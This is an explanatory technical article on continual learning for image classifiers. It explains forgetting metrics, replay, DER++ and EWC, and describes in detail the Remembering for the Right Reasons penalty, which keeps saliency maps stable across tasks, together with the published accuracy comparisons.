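# Keeping a model's reasons stable through further training: explanation-consistency penalties in continual learning

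## Continual learning, forgetting and explanations of a prediction

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. After such training, a model can give the same answers as before but base them on different evidence. Explanation-consistency penalties are a family of training methods meant to prevent this. Suppose an image classifier learns 100 species of bird, then ten new species in each of ten further tasks. After the first task, it correctly labels a photograph "yellow warbler" based on the bird's plumage and bill. Ten tasks later, it still gives the photograph that label, but based on the foliage around the bird. An accuracy test would not detect this change, though the classifier may well fail on the next warbler that sits on a bare wire. The foliage is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in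 the training photographs but not in general.

*Remembering for the Right Reasons* (Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues, 2020) measured where the evidence for a network's correct answers lay as it learned a sequence of tasks from CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. With ordinary training and a small store of old photographs to revisit, the most important point in the photograph fell on the bird in 80.0 per cent of correct answers just after each task. By the end of the sequence, this had dropped to 68.9 per cent of correct answers.

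### Forgetting and its measures

The bird classifier faces class-incremental learning, in which each task adds new classes and the model must choose among all classes seen so far without being told which task an image comes from. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) illustrate this with musical instruments in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. A network first learns pianos and guitars, later saxophones and violins, and must then tell all four apart, although it never saw a guitar and a violin in the same task. In the easier, task-incremental version, the network is told which pair to choose from. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that if a task holds only one class, naming the task reveals the class.

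Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Training on a new task moves the network's weights towards values that suit the new data, and nothing in that data keeps them near the values that suited the old. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that the many small weight changes do not mostly cancel out, contrary to the theory that had led some researchers in the 1980s to expect only mild damage. The same network learns both tasks if it sees their data mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

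*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a network can forget. The researchers split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. A network trained on all the data at once reached 92.2 per cent accuracy. When trained on the tasks in order, with no measure to prevent forgetting, it ended at 19.6 per cent, about what a network would score by sorting every image into one of the last two classes.

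The standard measures are all calculated from a table of accuracies. The numbers here are made up for illustration and give the percentage of correct answers on each task's test images.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 84 | 90 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define average accuracy and backward transfer as

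$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, 75. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on the old tasks from just after the model learned each one to the end of training. Accuracy fell by 20 points on task 1 and 15 on task 2, so backward transfer is −17.5. A positive value would mean that later training had helped the earlier tasks.

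Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right).$$

Forgetting on Task 1 is 24 points, measured from its peak of 84, and average forgetting is 19.5 points. Backward transfer does not count the temporary gain from 80 to 84.

Average accuracy doesn't show how a method fails, because a network that learns nothing new and a network that keeps nothing old can have the same mean. The name is also ambiguous. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing methods, call the bottom-row mean "last accuracy" and use "average accuracy" for the mean over all stages of training, which is 80.7 for this table. All these measures count only right answers, so the warbler adds nothing to forgetting under any of them.

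### The usual remedies

Replay keeps a small store of past examples, the replay buffer, and mixes them into later training. The training loss is the sum of the losses on the new data and the stored examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Buzzega and colleagues, a buffer of 200 images raised final accuracy from 19.6 to 44.8 per cent, and a buffer of 5,120 images raised it to 82.5 per cent. The drawbacks of replay are the storage the buffer needs, the computation used to train repeatedly on old data and, with medical or personal images, the risk to the privacy of the people in them.

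Output distillation penalises changes in the model's outputs relative to an earlier version of it. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, do this without old data. Before training on a new task, they run the existing network on the new task's images and record the probabilities it gives for the old classes. They then train the network to predict the correct labels for the new classes while keeping its old-class probabilities on the same images close to the recorded ones. However, the new images may represent the old domain poorly. For example, a network's outputs on photographs of gulls reveal little about how it separates two warblers. On class-incremental CIFAR-10, the method's final accuracy was 19.6 per cent, no better than training with no measure against forgetting.

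DER++, the stronger of two methods that Buzzega and colleagues propose, combines distillation with replay. Each entry in the buffer holds an image $x$, its label $y$ and the network's logits $z$ (its raw class scores, before conversion into probabilities) at the moment of storage. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\ell\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big),$$

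averaged over entries from the buffer, where $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the current logits, $f_\theta(x)$ for the current probabilities and $\ell$ for the ordinary classification loss. With 200 stored images this reached 64.9 per cent, some 20 points above plain replay. The label term is there because stored logits preserve whatever the network computed at the time, including any bias towards the classes it had just been learning.

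Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced, leaves data and outputs aside and penalises changes in the weights. When a network that has learned task A moves on to task B, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2.$$

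The penalty on each weight $\theta_i$ grows with the square of its distance from its old value $\theta^*_{A,i}$, and $F_i$ sets how steeply. $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information matrix and estimates how much the model's probabilities on task A change when that weight changes. In the comparison by Buzzega and colleagues, a later variant of EWC did well when the classes stayed the same and only the images changed. On 20 tasks of digits with scrambled pixels, it scored 75.8 per cent, against 40.7 for plain training. On class-incremental CIFAR-10, it scored 19.5 per cent.

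DER++ and EWC both still appear in recent work. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) runs DER++ as a baseline on chest X-rays from four hospitals. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes EWC as one approach to continued training of foundation models, which are large models that users adapt to many purposes.

These remedies protect labels on stored data, outputs or weights. Chaudhry and colleagues observe that researchers usually define a network's knowledge by its input-output behaviour or its parameters, and neither definition includes the reasons for a prediction. A network that relies on the bird and one that relies on the leaves can give the same label, and even the same logits, for a stored photograph of the warbler among leaves, so replay and DER++ may not favour either network. EWC comes closer to protecting reasons, because a network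 whose weights never changed would also keep its reasons. But EWC judges a weight's importance by its effect on the old outputs and leaves the other weights fairly free to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on many weight settings having the same performance, which makes it likely that one of them also suits the new task. Those settings may not use the same evidence. Methods that address evidence are rare. *XAI-Guided Continual Learning* (2025), a review, finds that only a few continual-learning methods use explainability techniques.

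### Saliency maps and the methods that produce them

An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, which scores each region of the image by its importance to the prediction. A saliency map laid over the image in colour is a heatmap. The definition of importance varies between explainers.

Gradient methods measure sensitivity, which is how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This differs from how much each pixel contributed to the score. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, which is little enough computation to repeat throughout training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, note that gradients can be uninformatively small for inputs far from the decision boundary, where the network's confidence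 is high and small changes would not alter its prediction. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed a network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image, each with slight random noise added. Grad-CAM, the most important explainer in the next section, uses gradients at a late layer of the network and returns a coarser map.

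*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which measures how much each feature adds to a prediction. SHAP starts from the model's average output with no features revealed, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. Since the result depends on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose a model's score for "warbler" is 0.1 with nothing revealed, 0.7 with the bird alone, 0.5 with the leaves alone and 0.9 with both. The bird adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.5. The leaves add 0.4 or 0.2, so their value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between 0.1 and 0.9. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the average from a sample.

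Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the score, but it does so by working backwards from the output through the network's connections. Each neuron passes all the relevance it receives to the neurons that fed it, in shares that depend on how much each contributed, until the relevance reaches the input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares this conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which the current into a junction equals the current out. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. The rules for splitting relevance at each layer are heuristic, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) acknowledges, so a different rule yields a different relevance map for the same prediction.

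Lundberg and Lee call an explainer consistent if a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. They prove that, among explainers that split a prediction into a sum of feature scores, only the values SHAP is built on combine consistency with two other basic requirements, including that the scores add up to the output. Consistency matters for models that go on learning because an explainer without it could show the bird losing importance between two tasks when the network had come to rely on it more.

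### Output, explanation and computation

The output is the label or class scores that the model returns. The computation is what the network does with the input to produce them. The explanation is what an explainer returns for a given model and input. Lundberg and Lee treat the explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original. Ross and colleagues similarly distinguish a classifier's "implicit decision rules", which every classifier has, from an explanation, which should give reliable information about those rules.

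A model's output, its computation and the explanation of its prediction can change separately. In the warbler's case, the computation changed and the output did not. In the barbell video, the gradient fluctuated sharply while the output stayed fairly steady. Explanation drift, a change in a saliency map between two stages of training, may therefore reflect new reasons or be largely noise. A map can also stay the same while the computation changes. The Grad-CAM maps that Ebrahimi and colleagues store for one of their networks are seven-by-seven grids, so each map summarises the work of millions of weights in 49 numbers.

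How much an explanation map reveals about the computation depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually determined the output. Ross and colleagues argue that if "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", then pushing the explanations towards expert knowledge should push the behaviour the same way. Their whole approach depends on that condition, as does every explanation-consistency penalty.

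Ebrahimi and colleagues propose that a network forgets partly because it can no longer rely on the reasoning it used for an earlier image, so preserving that reasoning should also protect accuracy. Their method, Remembering for the Right Reasons (RRR), stores a saliency map alongside each image in the replay buffer and penalises the network when its current map differs from the stored one. They show a bird from the second task for which, under plain replay, the map drifts from the original and the prediction becomes wrong. This example fits their hypothesis and, equally well, a simpler explanation in which new training overwrites the weights and damages both the map and the prediction, without either causing the other. To separate the two explanations, one can hold the map in place, as RRR does, and see whether accuracy improves.

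RRR's forerunner is a 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues, whose title it echoes. They trained networks on fixed datasets rather than sequences of tasks, and penalised large gradients wherever an annotation marked part of the input as irrelevant. They defined a model as right for the right reasons only if its rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. RRR replaces expert knowledge with the map the network produced when it first learned the image, so an explanation counts as right if it matches the earlier one, even if the network learned to recognise its first warblers from the foliage.

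## How the penalty on changed explanations works

RRR adds to ordinary replay by storing saliency maps at the end of each task and penalising changes to them during later tasks.

### The training procedure

Ebrahimi and colleagues repeat four steps for every task:

1. Train the network on the new task. At each update, compute the ordinary classification loss and, for images in the buffer, the penalty for changed maps. Add the two and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the sum.
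2. When training on the task ends, draw a random sample of its images and put them in the replay buffer with their labels.
3. Run the explainer on each of these images, using the network as it is at that moment, and store the map with the image as its reference explanation.
4. Test the network on all the tasks so far and go on to the next.

The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert s_\theta(x_i) - \hat{s}_i\big\rVert_1 .$$

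Here $m$ is the number of images in the buffer, $s_\theta(x_i)$ is the map that the explainer returns for image $x_i$ with the current network, and $\hat{s}_i$ is the reference map of that image. The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two maps, cell by cell. The penalty is the average of these distances over the buffer. Training then minimises

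$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss, which under plain replay covers new and buffered images alike.

Like the distillation term in DER++, the penalty keeps the network close to a record of its earlier behaviour, but the record is a stored explanation map instead of stored logits. DER++ squares the difference, so its pull weakens as the logits approach their stored values, whereas an absolute difference pulls on a map cell with the same strength whatever the size of the gap.

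In the few-shot bird experiment, the first task had 100 species and 3,000 training photographs, and each of the ten later tasks had ten species with five training photographs per species. The buffer kept four photographs of each species from the first task and one of each later species, for a total of 500 by the end. When a photograph is first stored, its current and reference maps are the same, so its penalty is zero. The penalty becomes positive when training on new species changes the current map.

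The procedure computes each reference map only once, at the end of the task that the image comes from. During the eleventh task, the map for a warbler from the first task still comes from the network as it was after the first task, and the map for a gull from the fifth task comes from the network as it was after the fifth. If the procedure instead recomputed every map at the end of each task, small changes could accumulate over many tasks without ever causing a large penalty.

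The penalty compares maps cell by cell, so the network must also process a stored photograph in the same position each time. In the journal version of their paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues say they resized the bird photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random crops of 224 by 224. Two such crops can differ by up to 32 pixels in each direction, which is the width of one cell in a seven-by-seven map. A new crop of a stored photograph could produce a penalty even if the network had not changed. The storage figures in the conference paper are based on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which suggests that the buffer held photographs already cropped.

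### Grad-CAM and a worked example

A layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of one layer, called the target layer, into one saliency map. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are closest to whole object parts such as wings.

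Let $A_k(p)$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $p$ of a grid with $n$ cells, and let $y$ be the logit for the class to be explained. Grad-CAM computes a weight $\alpha_k$ for each feature map and then the saliency map $S$:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad S(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k}\alpha_k A_k(p)\Big).$$

The first formula measures how much the logit would change, averaged over all positions, if feature map $k$ became slightly stronger. The second adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its $\alpha$. ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero, so the result shows only the regions that count in favour of the class.

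A very small network can show how this penalty differs from a penalty on outputs. Suppose the target layer has two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. On a photograph of a warbler, the first map responds to plumage, with a 1 in the top-left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the second responds to foliage, with a 1 in the bottom-right cell and zeros elsewhere. The logit for "warbler" is a weighted sum of the two maps' averages, which are both ¼.

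After the first task, the weights are 3.2 for plumage and 0.8 for foliage. The logit is 3.2 × ¼ + 0.8 × ¼ = 1.0. Raising any cell of the plumage map by a small amount raises the logit by 3.2/4 = 0.8 times that amount, so $\alpha$ is 0.8 for plumage and, by the same calculation, 0.2 for foliage. The saliency map therefore has 0.8 in the top-left cell, 0.2 in the bottom-right cell and zeros in the other two. After a later task, the weights are 1.2 and 2.8.

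| | Weight on plumage | Weight on foliage | Logit | Top-left cell | Bottom-right cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After a later task | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In this network, the cells of the saliency map add up to the logit. The logit is the same, so an output penalty such as the one in DER++ is 0. The explanation penalty is |0.3 − 0.8| + |0.7 − 0.2| = 1.0. Half of the evidence has moved from the bird to the leaves, and the L1 distance counts it twice, as a loss for the bird and a gain for the leaves.

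The penalty's gradient also moves the weights back toward their original values. The penalty falls by ¼ for each unit added to the plumage weight and by ¼ for each unit taken from the foliage weight. With a learning rate of 0.4, one update changes the weights from 1.2 and 2.8 to 1.3 and 2.7, and the penalty drops from 1.0 to 0.95. Twenty such updates restore the original weights, and the logit stays at 1.0 throughout. In real training, the loss on the new task also changes these weights, and they settle where the two gradients cancel.

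The L1 distance also responds to changes in the strength of the evidence, even when its distribution across the image stays the same. Suppose both of the original weights double, to 6.4 and 1.6. The network still relies on plumage four times as much as on foliage, but the logit is now 2.0 and the two cells are 1.6 and 0.4. The penalty is again 1.0, as large as when the network switched to the leaves. RRR may therefore discourage a network from becoming more confident about an old image for the same reasons as before. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) bases one of its own penalties on cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall strength. In this example, a cosine penalty on the whole map would be zero for the doubling and about 0.4 for the switch to the leaves.

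### Differentiating through an explanation

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight affects the loss. When the loss includes a penalty on changed maps, the gradient depends on how each weight affects the map, so the explainer must be differentiable. An explainer that returned a list of the three most important regions would not work, because a small change in a weight would usually leave the list unchanged and occasionally alter it abruptly, and neither result shows which way to move the weight.

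Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore limit RRR to white-box explainers, which use internal quantities of the network such as gradients. They consider black-box explainers, which only query the network for outputs, usable only after training. Mathematically, however, some black-box explainers could also be used during training. Some average the network's outputs over many partly masked copies of an image, and this average is differentiable with respect to the weights. SHAP values estimated from a sample are also differentiable, because they are weighted sums of outputs. The greater obstacle is the amount of computation, since one map can take hundreds or thousands of passes through the network. LRP needs far less computation, and Elisha and colleagues trained a version of RRR that uses LRP maps instead of Grad-CAM.

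Gradient-based maps have a complication of their own, because they already consist of derivatives. In the small network, $\alpha$ for plumage is the derivative of the logit with respect to a cell of the plumage map, which equals $w_1/4$, where $w_1$ is the plumage weight. To find how $w_1$ affects the penalty, training has to differentiate this derivative once more:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_1}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_1(p)}\right) = \frac{\partial}{\partial w_1}\left(\frac{w_1}{4}\right) = \frac{1}{4}.$$

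The result is a mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to an activation and once with respect to a weight. The ¼ is the same factor that set the size of the updates above.

In a full network, the software runs the image forward to get the logit and then backward to get the map. It then computes the penalty and runs backward again through both passes. Because the penalty is a single number, this last pass gives its derivative for every weight directly, without a full table of second derivatives for every pair of weight and colour value. ResNet-18, the 18-layer network in most of the RRR experiments, has about 11 million weights, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so the table would have more than a trillion entries. The last pass takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the map. The software must also keep the intermediate results of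 both earlier passes in memory until the update is complete.

Grad-CAM keeps this computation small. Its $\alpha$ values depend only on the derivative of the logit with respect to the target layer. When that is the last convolutional layer, very few operations lie between the two, and only those need differentiating twice. The map also depends on earlier weights through the feature maps themselves, but an ordinary backward pass computes those gradients. The derivative in a vanilla (plain) gradient map runs all the way back to the image, so training must differentiate twice through the whole network.

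The ReLU in the Grad-CAM formula limits what the penalty can repair. If training on a new task pushes the plumage weight in the small network down to −0.4, the total in the top-left cell becomes −0.1, which the ReLU sets to 0 in the map. The difference from the stored 0.8 adds 0.8 to the penalty, but a small increase in the weight leaves the cell at 0, so the penalty's gradient for that weight is zero. Other parts of the loss, such as the label term, would have to bring the total back above zero before the penalty could affect the weight.

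### Storage and computing time

The table compares the three explainers for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with four bytes for each number. The Grad-CAM row assumes ResNet-18.

| Explainer | Passes for one map | Numbers in the map | Storage for one map | Storage for 2,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | One forward, one backward | 50,176 | 201 kB | 401 MB |
| SmoothGrad | 40 forward, 40 backward | 50,176 | 201 kB | 401 MB |
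| Grad-CAM | One forward, one backward as far as the target layer | 49 | 196 bytes | 0.4 MB |

Ebrahimi and colleagues used a buffer of 2,000 photographs for ImageNet100, a set of 100 classes from ImageNet. They put each photograph at 602 kB, so the photographs take up about 1.2 GB, and the Grad-CAM maps add 0.4 MB. The 602 kB figure is based on four bytes for each colour value, whereas uncompressed images usually need only one. At one byte per value, the map would still add only about 0.1 per cent to the size of the photograph. The 100 logits that DER++ would store for the same photograph take 400 bytes, about twice as much as the map.

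Grad-CAM maps are small because they are coarse. Each cell of a seven-by-seven map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. For the tiny images of CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the map takes 36 bytes, enough for nine numbers. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two other networks the researchers tried, have maps of 13 by 13 cells, which take 676 bytes. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that larger maps are one reason RRR improved accuracy more on ImageNet100 than on CIFAR-100.

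SmoothGrad needs as much storage as the vanilla gradient but much more computing time. The researchers needed 40 noisy copies of an image to make a noticeable difference to the map. If an update revisits ten stored photographs, the vanilla gradient requires ten forward and backward passes to make the maps, and SmoothGrad requires 400. Training then has to differentiate through all of them. SmoothGrad also draws new noise each time, so two maps of the same image differ slightly even when the network is unchanged, and the penalty never quite reaches zero. In the bird experiment, SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient led to similar accuracy, and Grad-CAM did 2 to 3 points better than either.

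Ebrahimi and colleagues report how much storage RRR needs but not how much longer training takes. The closest measurement is for a different method, described in Saha and Roy's *Saliency Guided Experience Packing for Replay in Continual Learning* (2023). That method uses Grad-CAM to find the most important part of each image and stores only that patch, so more images fit in the same buffer. On a single graphics card, it took up to about 30 per cent longer to train than plain replay, including the time for choosing the patches and for filling in their missing surroundings with zeros whenever the network revisits them. RRR's overhead could well be larger, because it computes maps throughout later training and differentiates through each one, whereas Saha and Roy's method computes them only at the end of each task and never differentiates through them.

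### The weight of the penalty

The effect of a penalty depends on its weight relative to the rest of the loss. DER++ and EWC both have coefficients that set this weight. In the conference paper, the update rule for RRR adds the penalty to the task loss with no coefficient, which taken literally means a weight of 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the same rule in the journal version. Neither version describes a search for the best weight, so it is unclear whether the experiments used a weight of 1 or a tuned value that the formula omits.

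Saha and Roy tuned the weight when they ran RRR on the bird photographs as a comparison for their own method. They tried 10, 100 and 1,000, and 100 worked best, according to the supplement to their paper. This result doesn't indicate what weight Ebrahimi and colleagues used, because the conditions were different. Saha and Roy's network went through the training data only once and was given each image's task at test time.

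A weight of 100 is also less extreme than it sounds if the software averages the differences over the cells of a map. The L1 distance adds them up, so with 49 cells, a weight of 100 on the average equals a weight of about 2 on the sum. The right weight also depends on the size of the numbers in the maps, which varies with the explainer and the network. Anyone who applies RRR to a new problem therefore has to choose the weight again, and RRR may do poorly in a comparison only because the weight was wrong.

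### Use with methods that have no replay buffer

Ebrahimi and colleagues also added RRR to EWC and to Learning without Forgetting, Li and Hoiem's distillation method, and accuracy rose by a few points in most cases. It is unclear how they did this, because the penalty compares a stored image's current map with its reference map, and neither method keeps old images. The conference paper describes both as having no memory for replay "or storing explanations". The journal version drops the words about storing explanations but still says the methods have no replay buffer and don't revisit the raw data. Storing only the reference maps would not be enough, because the network can't produce a current map without the image.

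Two procedures could explain the experiment. The researchers may have kept old images only to compute the penalty, without training on their labels. Or they may have run the old network on the new task's images, as Learning without Forgetting does, and used the resulting maps as references. This would need no old images, but like that method, it would work less well when the new images represent the old ones poorly.

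The difference affects how strongly the result supports the penalty. Under the first procedure, EWC with RRR had access to old images that EWC alone did not, so some of the improvement could come from those images rather than from the maps. Under the second, both methods had the same data, so the improvement would be better evidence for the penalty. The two published versions do not make clear which procedure the researchers used.

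### What the penalty leaves free

The penalty applies only to images in the buffer. In the bird experiment, the buffer held four of about 30 training photographs for each species in the first task. A network that keeps the right map for those four will often keep similar maps for other photographs of the species, because the same weights produce them all, but the loss doesn't require it. Saha and Roy attribute much of the forgetting under small buffers to overfitting, in which the network fits the few stored examples closely but loses what they have in common with others. A network could overfit to maps in the same way, learning to reproduce 500 stored maps while still relying on foliage in photographs outside the buffer.

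Images from the current task are also exempt because they have no reference explanations yet. Elisha and colleagues apply their own penalties only to replayed images for the same reason. While the network learns a new species, it can use any evidence that produces the right label. RRR then stores the resulting map whatever it shows, which is Elisha and colleagues' main objection to the method.

For images in the buffer, the penalty covers only what the explainer measures, and a Grad-CAM map explains the logit of a single class. Suppose the warbler photograph keeps its original map and its logit of 1.0, but the leaves now give a species from a later task a logit of 1.5. The network gives the wrong label, yet the penalty is still zero. RRR relies on the label loss from replay to prevent this.

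The map also omits evidence against a class, because ReLU replaces it with zero. If a region counts slightly against "warbler" after the first task and strongly against it later, the map shows 0 both times. The map records the location and strength of the evidence but not which features produce it, so a network could switch from one feature to another in the same cell without changing the map.

With some explainers, the penalty constrains the network even less. If an explainer's map hardly changes when the network's weights do, the penalty will be close to zero whatever the network has learned since. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM pass earlier researchers' checks of whether a map responds to changes in a network's weights and training data, while several other explainers, including Guided Backpropagation, do not.

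## Effects on accuracy and forgetting

In every experiment that Ebrahimi and colleagues published, replay with RRR ended with higher accuracy than plain replay. In October 2026, researchers with a competing method reran the comparison and found an even larger gain. But DER++, which stores old logits instead of old explanations, gained almost as much in that rerun, so it is unclear how much of RRR's benefit comes from the explanations.

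### The original experiments

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran each experiment three times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on all classes after the last task, with the standard deviation across runs.

| | Tasks | Plain replay | Replay with RRR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, few-shot | 11 | 19.8 ± 0.9 | 23.6 ± 0.7 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 39.1 ± 1.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 30.2 ± 0.5 | 31.2 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
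| ImageNet100 | 10 | 50.1 ± 1.1 | 55.1 ± 0.7 | 5.0 |

RRR's gain is at least four times the standard deviation on CUB-200 and ImageNet100. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the gain is smaller than the standard deviation and can't be distinguished from chance with three runs. RRR helped more early in that sequence, leading by 4 points after the second task.

The CIFAR-100 figures are also oddly regular. In all 28 tests after the first task, across both versions of the experiment, the published average for RRR is a whole number of points above the one for plain replay (78.5 against 74.5, for instance, or 58.7 against 56.7). Differences between averages of three separate runs would normally include fractions of a point. The cause is unclear, but the pattern is a reason to give more weight to independent reruns.

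These figures all measure accuracy over every class seen so far, so they show that RRR improved accuracy but not how much of the improvement came from reduced forgetting.

Every method had low accuracy in the few-shot bird experiment. Training without a buffer ended at 17.1 per cent. Replay added 2.7 points, and RRR added another 3.8. RRR also added about 3 points to three more elaborate methods. iCaRL, which compares a new image with stored examples of each class, rose from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. EEIL, which adds a round of training on a balanced set of examples, rose from 22.1 to 25.2 per cent. TOPIC, which is designed to preserve the arrangement of the classes in the network's feature space, rose from 26.2 to 29.2 per cent.

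Through the eighth task, TOPIC with RRR stayed within 2 points of joint training, in which a network has the data of all tasks at once. The gap then widened to 3.5, 4.8 and finally 6.4 points, with joint training at 35.6 per cent. By the end, RRR had closed about a third of the gap between TOPIC and joint training. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that RRR brings TOPIC "nearly on-par with joint training", but their results support this for only the first eight tasks. The description better fits their result for iTAML, a method that also predicts which task an image comes from. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, iTAML reached 79.7 per cent with RRR and 77.8 without it, while joint training reached 80.0.

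### Explainers and networks

The gain on the bird photographs depended on the explainer and the network.

| Network | Explainer | Numbers in the map | Plain replay | With RRR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Grad-CAM | 49 | 19.8 | 23.6 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Vanilla gradient | 50,176 | 19.8 | 21.5 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-18 | SmoothGrad | 50,176 | 19.8 | 21.5 | 1.7 |
| SqueezeNet | Grad-CAM | 169 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 3.0 |
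| AlexNet | Grad-CAM | 169 | 19.1 | 21.2 | 2.1 |

Every combination of explainer and network improved on plain replay, so the effect does not depend on any one of either. But the results don't fit the suggestion that larger maps contributed to the bigger gains on ImageNet100. Here, the smallest maps went with the largest gain, and the two explainers that score every pixel did worst. The networks differ in other ways too, but the first three rows all use ResNet-18.

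One possible reason is that Grad-CAM maps are built from the network's late feature maps, whereas gradient maps contain only sensitivities. A penalty on Grad-CAM maps therefore also discourages changes in the features, which could reduce forgetting even if the maps were poor explanations.

### Stored outputs against stored explanations

Elisha and colleagues used RRR as one of the baselines for their own method, which outscored it on all five benchmarks. They started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, gave every replay method a buffer of 1,000 images, and ran each method five times with different random seeds and task orders. Their version of CUB-200 was not few-shot and had ten tasks of 20 species each. The other four benchmarks were DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six visual styles; ImageNet-R, which has artistic renditions of objects; ImageNet-A, which has natural photographs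 that classifiers often mislabel; and ObjectNet, which has objects in varied poses and against varied backgrounds.

The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations, and forgetting in points.

| | Accuracy: replay | Accuracy: DER++ | Accuracy: RRR | Forgetting: replay | Forgetting: DER++ | Forgetting: RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 64.34 ± 0.92 | 71.45 ± 0.72 | 72.21 ± 0.78 | 14.25 | 9.62 | 9.10 |
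| DomainNet | 61.92 ± 0.81 | 68.02 ± 0.58 | 68.25 ± 0.33 | 8.92 | 5.74 | 5.66 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.38 ± 0.68 | 69.81 ± 0.48 | 70.13 ± 0.65 | 11.85 | 7.82 | 7.66 |
| ImageNet-A | 55.01 ± 0.45 | 61.43 ± 0.38 | 61.73 ± 0.43 | 19.43 | 12.53 | 12.06 |
| ObjectNet | 57.84 ± 0.52 | 64.44 ± 0.42 | 64.82 ± 0.32 | 17.24 | 11.34 | 10.87 |

RRR beat plain replay by 6 to 8 points in accuracy and cut forgetting by more than a third. These results are stronger evidence that RRR reduces forgetting than anything in the original accuracy tables. But DER++ achieved at least 90 per cent of that accuracy gain on every benchmark. RRR's lead over DER++ ranged from 0.23 points on DomainNet to 0.76 on CUB-200.

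On each benchmark, RRR's lead over DER++ is smaller than the standard deviation across runs of at least one of the two methods, and an ordinary t-test on the published figures shows no significant difference on any of the five. But RRR leads on all five, by an average of 0.40 points. If the benchmarks are treated as independent, the standard error of that average is about 0.15, so the lead is probably not due to chance. Elisha and colleagues report significance tests only for their own method against the best baseline, not for RRR against DER++.

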